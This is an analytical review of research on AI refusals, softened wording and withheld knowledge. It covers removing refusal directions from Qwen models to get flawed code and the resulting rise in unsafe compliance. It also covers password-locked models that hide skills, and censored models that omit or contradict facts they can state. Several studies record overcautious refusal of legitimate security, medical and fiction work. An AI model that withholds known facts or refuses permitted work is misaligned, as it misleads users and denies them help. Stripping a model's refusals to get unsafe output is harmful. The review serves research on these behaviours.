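These tests use questions that the original models already answered. A model can keep its general knowledge and still be bad at the task it used to refuse, perhaps because it was never good at it. *Willing but Unable* tested this possibility on three sizes of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. Each model had to rewrite a safe Python program so that it contained one well-known kind of security flaw. Researchers need pairs of safe and flawed programs to train software that detects flaws, but models often refuse to write the flawed versions.

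Each model rewrote 70 programs three times. Of these programs, 20 were longer web applications and 50 were short extracts. Three automatic checkers scanned for the flaw, and two of the researchers examined everything that any checker flagged. The table gives the results before and after removing refusals, which left refusal rates at or near zero in all three models.

| Model and programs | Refused before | Succeeded before | Succeeded after |
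|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, longer | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion, short | 7% | 50% | 48% |
| 7 billion, longer | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7 billion, short | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 14 billion, longer | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14 billion, short | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Before refusal was removed, the largest model wrote no flawed programs, the same result as a model unable to write them. Ranked by success rate alone, it would have come last. After the removal, it did the task about nine times in ten.

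The smallest model already refused very little, so there was almost no refusal to remove. It attempted nearly every request and failed at least half of them, before and after the removal. Its performance dropped slightly afterward, but within the variation between runs.

When the model failed, it sometimes copied the safe program unchanged and added a comment acknowledging the request. At other times it edited an unrelated part of the program and left the relevant line alone. After the removal, between 93% and 95% of its responses contained valid Python, but only 25% to 48% did what the request asked. Either a check for refusals or a check for well-formed code would have passed nearly all of the responses.

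On the longer programs, the 7-billion-weight model had refused 73% of the time but succeeded in 81% of the attempts it made. After the removal, it attempted everything and succeeded in 90%. According to the study, this suggests that removal merely let the model do what it could already do. The results are consistent with that interpretation, but the 81% is based on only 16 attempts, and the model may have refused harder programs more often.

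### How firm is the gap between small and large models?

The experiment covers one flaw, one programming language and one family of models. All the models ran in a compressed form to fit on an ordinary laptop, and compression may harm a small model more than a large one.

The researchers may also have missed some successes, because they counted a program as a failure without reading it if no checker flagged it. After the removal, the checkers flagged nothing in 123 of the smallest model's 210 programs, compared with 22 and 12 for the larger models. There was more room to miss successes in the smallest model, and finding them would have narrowed the difference between model sizes. *Willing but Unable* is therefore wrong to conclude that missed successes could only make this difference look smaller than it is. Finding them probably wouldn't have eliminated the difference, because the researchers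 looked at some of the failed programs and found the copying and the misplaced edits.

Calling the smallest model "unable" may also overstate what it lacks. It writes safe programs of this type correctly every time it is asked. The study suggests that safe code may be so common in its training data that the model keeps producing it even when asked for something else. If so, the failure comes partly from this tendency, and the model may know how to do the task. Its success rate can't show whether it lacks the knowledge or has it and doesn't use it.

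### When removal hardly helps and training helps a lot

*Ablating Safety*, by Isaac and Gervais, compares several ways of reducing refusals. One of them, training on examples of the task, can also change a model's habits. The test suite had 60 requests: 30 legitimate security jobs, such as repairing a faulty program or explaining what an update fixed; 20 general questions; and 10 requests that a model should refuse even when it helps with security work. Isaac and Gervais called compliance with these ten "unsafe compliance".

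The results below are averages over three general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. All figures are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version of the models | Security refusals | Security score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Random direction suppressed | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction suppressed | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
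| Four refusal directions suppressed | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Trained on general examples only | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Trained on authorised security tasks | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

Suppressing one refusal direction raised the security score by 0.04 and unsafe compliance by 0.37. The method improved the models' security work very little and made them comply with far more requests they should refuse.

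The gain was small partly because the original models refused only 17% of the security requests. If a refusal scores zero, their average of 0.46 over all requests corresponds to about 0.55 on the ones they attempted. Removing every refusal would therefore raise the overall score to at most 0.55, assuming the new answers were as good as the old ones. After suppression, the models still refused 11% of requests, which implies a score of about 0.49. The measured score was 0.50, so the models seem to have answered a few more requests at their usual standard. By the same calculation, training on security tasks must have done more than end refusals, since that alone would raise the score to about 0.55 and the trained models scored 0.87.

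The gain of 0.04 may not be due to suppressing the refusal direction. Suppressing a random direction lowered security refusals by the same amount, and training on general examples with no security content produced the same score of 0.50. But suppressing the random direction did not change unsafe compliance, so the refusal direction did have a specific effect on willingness in the ten forbidden cases. There is little sign that it had a specific effect on competence.

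### How much weight can 60 requests bear?

The unsafe compliance rate comes from ten requests to each of three models, so its rise from 0.10 to 0.47 means an increase from 3 responses in 30 to 14. That is a large increase, but a few responses more or less would change its size considerably. The scoring rule is also crude, because it counts any response that doesn't refuse and contains procedural language, whether or not the steps would work.

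The security scores call for caution because suppression seemed to harm the largest Qwen model in an earlier trial and help it in a later one. Isaac and Gervais first tested suppression on 26 of the requests, and the security scores of all three Qwen models fell, the largest model's from 0.61 to 0.53. With all 60 requests, the largest model's score rose from 0.39 to 0.54 and the middle one's from 0.53 to 0.59. Given the averages, the smallest model's score must have fallen from about 0.46 to about 0.37. The average gain of 0.04 is well within the range of these changes.

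The benefit of training is much larger and more stable. When the researchers repeated the test three times on the middle model, with some randomness in the wording of its answers, the trained version scored 0.88 and the version with one direction suppressed scored 0.47. But repeating the test cannot correct a flaw in the scoring. Rules score each answer by checking whether it matches a list of expected points, and a model may learn from 240 training examples how to write answers that match.

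Two results suggest that this happened to some extent. Training on security tasks also raised the score on general questions from 0.74 to 0.83, although the training examples included no general questions. The security examples seem more likely to have taught a clearer or more complete form of answer than general knowledge. The researchers also had the models repair four faulty programs and then ran the repaired code. The original version fixed one program. The trained version fixed two, as did the version with four directions suppressed, which had scored only 0.51 on the main test. Four programs are too few to prove much, but training's large advantage on the main test did not appear when the researchers checked whether the repaired code worked.

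However, improved form cannot fully explain the large gain in security work, because that gain required security examples. Training on general examples raised the general score even more, to 0.88, but barely changed the security score.

*Willing but Unable* and *Ablating Safety* both appeared in 2026, but the Qwen2.5 models they tested date from 2024 and are small by current standards. No one seems to have published a repetition of either experiment on models released in 2026. The newer results on general tests make it likely that removing refusal leaves most of these models' abilities intact, but they do not show how well the models perform the tasks they used to refuse.

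### Uncovering a skill or teaching it

The trained models in *Ablating Safety* may have already had the skill, or they may have learned it from the examples. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training as eliciting a skill if it makes already accessible behaviour more likely, and as creating one if it extends the range of things the model can do. The type of training does not determine which has happened. Good examples can teach behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning, often credited with producing new abilities, may only strengthen existing ones.

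Researchers can study how to uncover a hidden skill by starting with one the model is known to have. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that learned to show certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise behaved as if they lacked them. Training on a few good examples often restored a skill, even when the examples came from a narrow part of the subject. When researchers had no examples and could only reward good answers, they could often still recover the skill, but less reliably.

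A large gain from 240 examples could equally mean that the model already had the skill or that the skill is simple enough to learn from that few. The password experiment shows that hidden skills often return quickly, but not that every skill that appears quickly was hidden. Deliberately locked skills may also be easier to recover than skills a model fails to use for other reasons.

It is easier to tell whether a model already knew a fact than whether it already had a skill. Suppose a model will not discuss massacres, and someone trains it on twenty accurate accounts that never mention Amritsar. If it then names Dyer as the officer who gave the order to fire, it must have known the name already, because the examples could not have supplied it. A model whose developers had kept the subject out of its training data would have to invent the name. But a model may learn a skill from the examples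 themselves, just as a person who has seen twenty repaired programs can learn how to repair the next one.

For skills, the evidence has to be indirect. One test is to ask the original model for the same repair a hundred times. If it succeeds even occasionally, it could already do the repair, and training made it more reliable. Another is to train the model on one type of job and test it on a different type, since improvement there suggests something that the training examples did not contain. A third is to give the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks the skill and see whether it catches up. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions that could make these comparisons more exact.

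Isaac and Gervais do not report these comparisons. Their training examples and their test came from the same field of security work, so the jump to 0.87 probably combines the end of refusals, answers in a form that suits the scoring rules, and some skill that was either uncovered or new. If refusals score zero, ending them accounts for about a quarter of the gain. The shares of the other two are unknown.

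The smallest model in *Willing but Unable* would suit this kind of test. If it edited the right line in programs unlike those in the examples after seeing only a few, its earlier failures would look more like a tendency to write safe code than a lack of ability. If it needed thousands of examples, or improved only on close copies of them, the simpler explanation would be that it had lacked the ability.

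## Why do models that answer replace concrete words with euphemisms?

Softening is easiest to see in tasks that models almost never refuse. For *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues collected 23,347 English sentences from the web, each containing one of 599 sensitive expressions, mostly slurs and slang about race, gender or sexuality. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, to paraphrase each sentence three times, without giving any instruction about tone. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about one in 300, but its paraphrases were much milder than the originals.

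### Measuring how far the wording moved

To measure the change, the researchers defined four levels of sensitivity: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). The *sensitivity shift* for a level is the average change among sentences that started there:

$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum (\hat{c} - c)$$

Here $c$ is the level of the original sentence, $\hat{c}$ is the level of its paraphrase, and $N_c$ is the number of paraphrases of level-$c$ sentences. Suppose three sentences insult a landlord, which puts them all at level 3. One paraphrase is polite (1), one is casual (2), and one is still insulting (3). The shift is (−2 − 1 + 0) / 3 = −1.

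Ten native English speakers with research or teaching experience in linguistics rated a sample of 1,250 originals and one paraphrase of each. Two of them rated each sentence independently, without knowing whether it was an original. They could mark a sentence as too hard to classify. The final set contained labels for 2,269 of the 2,500 sentences.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases at the same level | Average shift |
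|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite (1) | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| Informal (2) | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory (3) | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo (4) | 15.6% | −1.70 |

Inconsistent ratings could explain some of this shift. Taboo is the highest rating, so an unchanged taboo sentence that was rated differently the second time would appear softened. But inconsistency alone would move about as many sentences up as down between any two levels, and a statistical test strongly rejected that pattern. The direction of the shift is therefore well supported, although 1.70 may overstate its size.

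The scale measures how offensive a sentence is, not how specific it is. Suppose a patient's husband says, "He threw up blood twice last night." A note that reads "two episodes of haematemesis overnight" is more formal and keeps every detail, while "some digestive discomfort" omits the blood and the number of episodes. Both would count as formal on the scale. One of the study's examples contains both kinds of change. The writer asks about the risk of HIV and addresses the reader with a homophobic slur. In one paraphrase, "oral sex" replaces a crude phrase and keeps its meaning, but "individual" replaces the slur and hides the insult.

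The experiment tested one model, now more than two years old, with one instruction. The sentences were chiefly insults, so they don't show how the model would describe a shooting or an injury. The experiment also didn't compare the model's paraphrases with human ones. People might soften these sentences too, because a paraphrase has to use different words and the closest substitute for a slur is often another slur. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that alignment, the training that makes a model follow its developer's guidelines, causes the softening. But they didn't test a base model, so their experiment can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the task.

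Six small open models, tested as substitutes for the human experts, chose the experts' label for only 35% to 52% of the sentences, and some tended to put a paraphrase at the same level as its original. An automatic check could therefore miss much of the softening that people see.

### Comparing a model before and after it becomes an assistant

Finding out whether training causes softening requires comparing versions of the same model. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for fiction, using four versions of OLMo, an open model with 32 billion weights. The first was the base model. The second added instruction tuning, and the third added preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better. The fourth added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

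Each version continued the same human-written stories from the same points, and a classifier labelled every sentence with its main emotion. The table gives approximate shares for continuations of 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Main emotion of the sentence | Human authors | Base model | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
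| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, so some reduction would have brought it closer to them. But training left the final version with less than half the human share, though sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after instruction tuning.

Qwen, Llama and Gemma changed in the same direction as OLMo. Conflict, surprise or curiosity was the main emotion in 55% to 68% of the sentences written by their base versions, and in 33% to 39% of those written by their tuned versions. Human authors were at about 41%, and OLMo ended at about 20%. The fall therefore seems general, but something particular to OLMo's training may explain why it fell so far below the human level.

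A fall in conflict may mean that a model describes a fight in milder words or that it writes a scene in which nobody fights. Only the first is softening, and the emotion labels cannot distinguish between the two.

Most of the narrowing in style happened by the end of instruction tuning, before any preference training. The researchers measured how much style varied from story to story, with human variation set at 1. The base model scored 6.03, and the later versions scored 0.84, 0.49 and 0.52. Part of the first drop may come from the request format, because the base model received only the story, while the other versions also received an instruction to continue it.

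Li and colleagues say that their results show where the change occurs but don't explain it. Instruction tuning may use so much task-oriented prose that models carry its style into fiction, or the people who compare answers may favour conventional ones.

### Do people reward polite answers?

The second suggestion is a common explanation for softening. In preference training, as *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes it, people choose between two answers to the same request. Developers can train a model directly on these choices or use them to build a *reward model*, which scores answers during later training. If people usually preferred "passed away" to "died", an assistant could learn to write "passed away".

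Direct evidence for this is weak. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) compared chosen and rejected answers in preference data and found politeness markers almost equally often in both. Chosen answers had a slightly more joyful and loving tone, and rejected ones a marginally angrier one. This gives little support to the simple version of the theory, but it does not rule out a preference for euphemism, since politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" aren't euphemisms.

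A small preference could still have a large effect. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), standard training can magnify slight patterns in preference data, and reward models may then give too much weight to superficial features such as length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a style-sensitive reward model can favour familiar phrasing over quality. Many euphemisms are stock phrases, so such a bias might favour them.

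None of these studies tests the whole path from a preference for mild words to an assistant that softens its wording, so this cause remains a plausible conjecture. One way to test it would be to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, marking the milder answer as better for the first copy and the blunter one for the second. If politeness rewards cause softening, the first copy should produce milder paraphrases than the second.

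### Training on rewritten answers

Developers can also change the examples a model imitates. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model produces its own examples. The model rewrites a sensitive request on the assumption that the user means well, keeping the user's need for information but removing the harmful content. It then rewrites its original answer to serve that need, and the researchers train it to give the rewritten answer to the original request.

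Eleven general principles guide the rewriting. The main one comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued that only preventing harm to others justifies restricting what someone does. Another is to make the smallest change that prevents the harm, which ought to protect a historian's request for plain facts.

The last step could still soften the wording. Suppose someone asks how soldiers slaughtered people at Amritsar, and the model rewrites this as a question about what happened there in 1919. "A gathering was dispersed by force" is a passable answer to the rewritten question, and training would then teach the model to give that answer to the original one. The training formula has no term for precision or harm.

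The researchers kept a rewritten answer only if a judge found it more helpful than the original. This should remove some vague answers, but when the original was a refusal, the judge may prefer even a vague answer.

Before any further training, the judge preferred Qwen3.5-27B's rewritten answers on 70.1% of 939 sensitive prompts and the originals on 3.7%. For Mistral-7B, it preferred the rewritten answers on 22.9% and the originals on 55.2%. The judge found no difference in harm in over 90% of comparisons for every model. The researchers report that training on the rewritten answers also improved helpfulness for most model families.

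SHARD shows how softening could arise, but these comparisons measure helpfulness and harm, so they don't show whether the prose became more clinical. SHARD may even make responses more concrete overall, because the starting point was often a refusal or general safety advice.

### Rewarding a safe partial answer

OpenAI's newer training gives models a more direct reason to be general. Yuan and colleagues call the method *safe-completion* training. A model learns to choose between answering in full, giving general guidance without working details, and declining while offering an alternative. During reinforcement learning, one program scores the response for safety and another for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

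$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. A detailed method might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general overview might score 0.6 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.6. A polite refusal with advice on protecting one's car might score 0.4 and 1.0, for a reward of 0.4. With these invented scores, training favours the overview.

The same formula should favour a concrete account of Amritsar. If the concrete account scores 1.0 on both measures and the vague one scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, their rewards are 1.0 and 0.5. The vague account then wins only if the concrete one's safety score falls below 0.5, perhaps because the grader misclassifies a description of violence as help with violence. But if the helpfulness grader barely penalises vagueness and gives the vague account 0.95, the vague account wins even when the concrete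 one scores 0.9 for safety. Softening could therefore come from a slightly overcautious safety grader combined with a helpfulness grader that gives little weight to specifics.

This method has the best experimental support of the causes considered here, at least as an explanation for deliberately general answers. OpenAI trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training, then tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On prompts with apparent harmful intent, safe responses from the safe-completion version scored more than a point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than those from the refusal-trained version. The safe-completion version often gave warnings, alternatives or permitted background information instead of a flat refusal. Human reviewers found its responses more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for the refusal-trained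 version.

When the safe-completion version broke the rules, its responses also tended to be less harmful, which the researchers attribute to less concrete detail. The clearest figures come from a comparison of two commercial models on biology prompts. There, 14.7% of GPT-5's rule-breaking responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older model trained to refuse. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the method may account for only part of the gap.

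It is less clear whether this training also makes harmless answers vaguer. The safe-completion version became slightly more helpful on harmless prompts, which is evidence against a large effect. However, a general helpfulness rating might not change when a model writes "loss of life" instead of "shot dead". The training also restricts answers to some historical questions by design, because OpenAI's grading guide classes a request for a historical description of a bomb recipe as one that could serve good or bad ends.

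Safe-completion training is unlikely to explain the euphemisms in GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, since OpenAI introduced that training with GPT-5, a year after GPT-4o-mini. The euphemisms probably come from something in the model's earlier training or in the task of paraphrasing.

### Steering the text away from a subject

Developers can also change what a model writes while it is writing, which is called *steering*. Strengthening or suppressing a refusal direction is one form of steering. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated another in *Prototype Language Models*, using an experimental model with 1.6 billion weights. In that model, part of the score for each possible next word comes from *prototypes*, patterns learned from training text that each favour certain words. The researchers found that 86 of the 16,384 prototypes were associated with sexual content and subtracted five times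 their contribution from the scores.

This could produce a euphemism. Suppose "shot" has a score of 2.0, of which 0.5 comes from prototypes about violence, and "died" has a score of 1.8, none of which does. The model would normally favour "shot", but subtracting five times 0.5 lowers that word's score to −0.5, so "died" becomes more likely. The sentence still reads well but no longer mentions a killing.

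Across 50,000 pairs of texts, a judge's average score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the average score for text quality stayed at about 1.0 out of 2. Fluency is therefore a poor sign of whether content has gone missing. The lower sexual content score could mean either that the model used milder words for the same events or that it changed the subject, which would be deflection.

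*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method that keeps a refusal but moves it towards explanation and constructive alternatives. These experiments show that steering can redirect fluent text, but not that commercial assistants soften their answers this way.

### Translation, medicine and fiction

Much of the evidence from translation concerns refusals. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 translations, or 0.55%, and PaLM-2, an older Google model, returned nothing for 23. The outcome could depend on the target language, as when one of these models translated a sentence about an exploding apartment into Polish, but the same sentence triggered a filter when the target was Czech. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that models with safety training sometimes declined to translate toxic text, and that a model trained further for translation declined less often.

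Other checks look for toxicity that a translation adds. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations for added toxicity, which supports the conclusion that the systems rarely make harmless sentences offensive. The paper concludes more broadly that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source, but the experiment does not support this, because the source sentences were non-toxic and left little to soften, and the check would not have detected a decrease in toxicity.

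*Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) comes closer to measuring softening. Its prompts accounted for toxicity when models translated Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The translations kept more of the offensive signals than before, which suggests some of the earlier loss was avoidable.

For medical text, the strongest evidence concerns what models leave out. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, found that five models gave patients less of the needed information than they gave doctors in matched cases, although the patient and doctor versions also differed in wording and register. Omission and softening can occur separately. A summary may say bluntly that soldiers shot a crowd but leave out who gave the order, or it may include every fact in clinical terms. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025)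 uses the term "soft censorship" for selective omission, which makes omission easy to confuse with softening.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, divided equally between moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Other models rated how faithfully each response matched the character. Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came between flawed people and egoists, so selfishness seems to have added more difficulty than the further step to malice.

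The researchers suspect that safety training suppresses manipulation and deceit even when a model is playing a role. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not compare base models with tuned ones, and a schemer with hidden motives may simply be harder to write than a kind person. Some of the failures also don't look like softening or euphemism, since models often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression, such as shouted threats.

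Of these studies, only *Narrative Flattening* compares the same models before and after training. None examines summaries of violent events, such as witness statements, where a lost detail could have serious consequences.

### What published rules ask for

Yuan and colleagues describe OpenAI's rule on wrongdoing as a test of whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The model may explain in general terms how car thieves work but should not give targeted instructions. If a user states a clear wish to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even the general information.

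This rule restricts usable detail, so it is no reason to describe a massacre vaguely. Naming the officer and the walled garden doesn't help anyone commit one. By the same reasoning, a novelist could describe a character shooting someone in plain words, but couldn't include a working method for making a weapon. OpenAI has separate rules for erotic content and hate speech, which may call for more restraint.

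The distinction matters for fiction because many of the subjects that models learn to refuse are central to novels, as *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) points out. A model that avoids such a subject altogether is more cautious than a rule about usable detail requires.

Gringras summarises Anthropic's position on medicine as putting helpfulness ahead of harmlessness when withholding information would cause harm, and reports similar statements by OpenAI. The patients in his scenarios had already explained why they couldn't follow the standard advice. In one, a man's psychiatrist had retired and he could not see another for six weeks. Giving such patients less information than their doctors would get is hard to reconcile with that position.

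These comparisons suggest that models are sometimes more cautious by default than published rules require. They can't show how often, partly because the paraphrasing experiment tested a model older than the rule on wrongdoing quoted here. It is also unclear whether a developer would consider a milder paraphrase a fault.

### Whose words are they?

There are good reasons to soften some text. Someone who asks for a summary of a forum thread has not necessarily agreed to read slurs aimed at people like them. A person who asks for a paraphrase of an angry email may want a version fit to send. Ferrara and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that rewriting an offensive post can be better than deleting it, because rewriting preserves the writer's point. Softening also makes abuse harder, because a program that faithfully rephrased every insult could turn one hateful message into hundreds of new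 ones.

But readers sometimes need the exact wording of an insult or threat. Suppose a witness says, "He called me a filthy liar and said he'd break my legs," and a translation reads, "He questioned my honesty and threatened me." The translation reports the threat but omits what he threatened to do, which a court may need to know to judge how serious it was. If the original contained a slur, removing it could also remove evidence of motive.

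Content moderators face a similar risk when they translate posts into English before checking them for abuse, the approach that *Translate, then Detect* examines. Staff can see when a post is missing because the translating model refused, but if the model softens the post, the classifier receives an inoffensive sentence and may approve it.

The better default therefore depends on whose words the model is handling. Users who ask for help with their own message may want a milder version, and they can compare it with what they wrote. But if the text records what somebody else said or did, softening it changes the record. The model can't always distinguish these cases. An explicit request to keep the original force may help, but a judge who reads only the translation may not know that the original was stronger, and so may not think to make that request.

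## Can a model answer and still withhold facts it knows?

A softened answer blurs a fact, but a model can also write plainly and omit the fact or state the opposite. If a model tells a student that nobody was shot at Amritsar, the cause may be ignorance, since models often get history wrong. Calling it withholding requires evidence that the same model can produce the correct account under other conditions, which is all that "knowing" a fact means here.

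In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in open models from Chinese developers. These models often refuse, deflect or write falsehoods about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Earlier experiments mostly relied on models researchers had trained to hide something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, for example, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to apply a fact without stating it. The censored models are a more realistic test because nobody designed their behaviour for an experiment.

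### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

The researchers had a model write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Hong Kong, COVID and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, answered each question five times. Another model scored the answers for accuracy, giving 0 for a false answer, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a true one. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, used ten to tune their methods and tested on the other 90. Because a refusal scored 50, this selection favoured questions that drew false answers over questions that Qwen always refused.

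To get a list of correct facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that answers such questions accurately, answer each question 20 times. Other models split these answers into single claims, and the researchers merged duplicates and had a model check the rest. They kept the facts that passed this check and appeared at least three times across the 20 answers, which left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about what led to the detention of the writer Liu Xiaobo in late 2008, the list includes the facts that he helped draft a manifesto called Charter 08 and that it advocated democratic freedoms.

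Each tested model then answered every question ten times. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, first decided whether each answer was a complete refusal. If not, it checked the answer against the list and recorded whether each fact was stated, omitted or contradicted. Vague statements count as omissions, so saying that Liu "had legal difficulties" would omit the manifesto. Saying that the police held him for tax fraud would contradict the list.

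Every step of the scoring relies on a model. Gemini 3 Flash both checked the facts and judged the answers, so the same factual error could affect both steps.

### What ordinary answers contained

The table gives averages for single answers, before the researchers tried to improve them. They tested three much larger models as well as the two Qwen3 models.

| Model | Facts stated | Answers that contradicted a fact | Complete refusals |
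|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (reference) | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 43.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 43.8% | 19.0% |

The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, so these rates are not typical for political questions. The reference model left out 18% of the facts on average, even though the list came from its own answers, because a single answer rarely covers 17 facts. Some omission is therefore normal, and only the much higher omission rates in the other rows need another explanation.

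Asking repeatedly explains part of the gap for Qwen3-32B. The researchers pooled its ten answers to each question and counted a fact as stated if more answers stated it than contradicted it. By this measure, the model stated 68.8% of the facts, so it could supply many that a typical answer omitted. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B stated only 26.5% of them and contradicted 43.8%. Based on these figures alone, it might not have known the rest.

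### Recovering the missing facts

The two kinds of method that worked best were changing the text around the question and training the model further on general examples of honesty. Neither kind supplied any information about the censored subjects. The next table pools ten answers per question and shows each model's results before and after the method that recovered the most facts from it.

| Model | Facts stated | Facts contradicted | Facts never mentioned |
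|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% → 85.9% | 22.2% → 8.3% | 9.0% → 5.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% → 73.2% | 43.8% → 20.2% | 29.8% → 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1% → 92.0% | 24.8% → 3.6% | 49.1% → 4.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% → 91.7% | 30.8% → 2.2% | 27.9% → 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% → 80.5% | 32.2% → 7.2% | 28.3% → 12.2% |

Honesty training worked best for Qwen3-VL-8B, while changing the surrounding text worked best for the other four models. Those four included the three large models, which were too big for the researchers to train. So the main result carried over to larger models, at least for methods that change the surrounding text.

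Qwen3-VL-8B provides the clearest evidence of withheld knowledge. It stated about a quarter of the facts before training on unrelated examples and nearly three quarters afterward. The examples could not have taught it why the police detained Liu Xiaobo. Qwen3-32B generated them, so the facts did not come from a Western model's text either.

Much fuller answers from these models can still contain false claims. After honesty training, the average answer from Qwen3-VL-8B stated 52.3% of the facts, up from 14.1%, but 37.0% of its answers still contradicted at least one. For DeepSeek-R1, the method that recovered the most facts reduced the share of such answers from 37.6% to 13.1%. The share for GPT-4.1-mini was 3.9%, which suggests that ordinary mistakes by the model or the judge explain only some of these contradictions.

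### Fewer refusals, but not always more truth

Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time, so it would have looked open if only refusals were counted, but more than a third of its answers contradicted an established fact. Reducing refusals did not reliably improve the answers. One method cut refusals to almost zero in both Qwen3 models, but the average score for accuracy and completeness fell from 42.8 to 37.9 out of 100 in the larger model and from 17.2 to 15.5 in the smaller.

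Casademunt and colleagues also tested copies of both models that someone else had modified to remove refusals. The modified Qwen3-32B stated more of the facts (61.2% per answer, up from 44.9%) and contradicted them less often. The modified Qwen3-VL-8B also stated more facts, but the share of its answers containing a contradiction rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. If refusals count as containing no falsehood, about 55% of the original model's non-refusal answers contradicted a fact, compared with 58% for the modified copy. Most of the increase would then come from the copy answering questions that the original refused. Removing refusals might help more on questions that a model always refuses, but the study largely excluded those.

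Refusals can also disappear between versions of a model while its answers become more slanted. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked several generations of Qwen 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. A judge scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refusals | Average score of the answers |
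|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Judged by refusals alone, censorship would appear to have ended in 2026. But the rise and fall in refusals is based on a handful of answers, and in a separate screen of 46 models, Frank found that most of the differences vanished when he increased the number of questions from 8 to 32. He also reports that AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did, so the exact scores should be given little weight. Still, only a very large error could have given neutral answers a score of 5.

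### Telling omission, falsehood and ignorance apart

You can't tell from a single bad answer whether a model lacks a fact or is withholding it. Ten answers are better evidence, and adding evidence from outside those answers is better still. In the invented cases below, a historian asks a model ten times who gave the order to fire at Amritsar.

| The ten answers | Other evidence | Most likely explanation |
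|---|---|---|
| Three name Dyer, seven name nobody | – | Omission of a known fact |
| None names anybody | The model names Dyer when asked in another language | Omission of a known fact |
| Three name Dyer, seven name O'Dwyer | The model labels "O'Dwyer gave the order" as false | Falsehood despite knowledge |
| All ten name O'Dwyer | Every other test produces O'Dwyer too | The model learned the wrong name |
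| Each names a different officer | No test produces Dyer | Ignorance, with invented answers |

A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model knows a fact when the fact is easy to guess. Li Hongzhi, the founder of the Falun Gong movement, left China in 1996. A model guessing at random among ten plausible years would name 1996 at least once in ten answers about 65% of the time, but three or more times only about 7% of the time. A model would not guess "Charter 08" at random, so a single mention is strong evidence that it knows the name.

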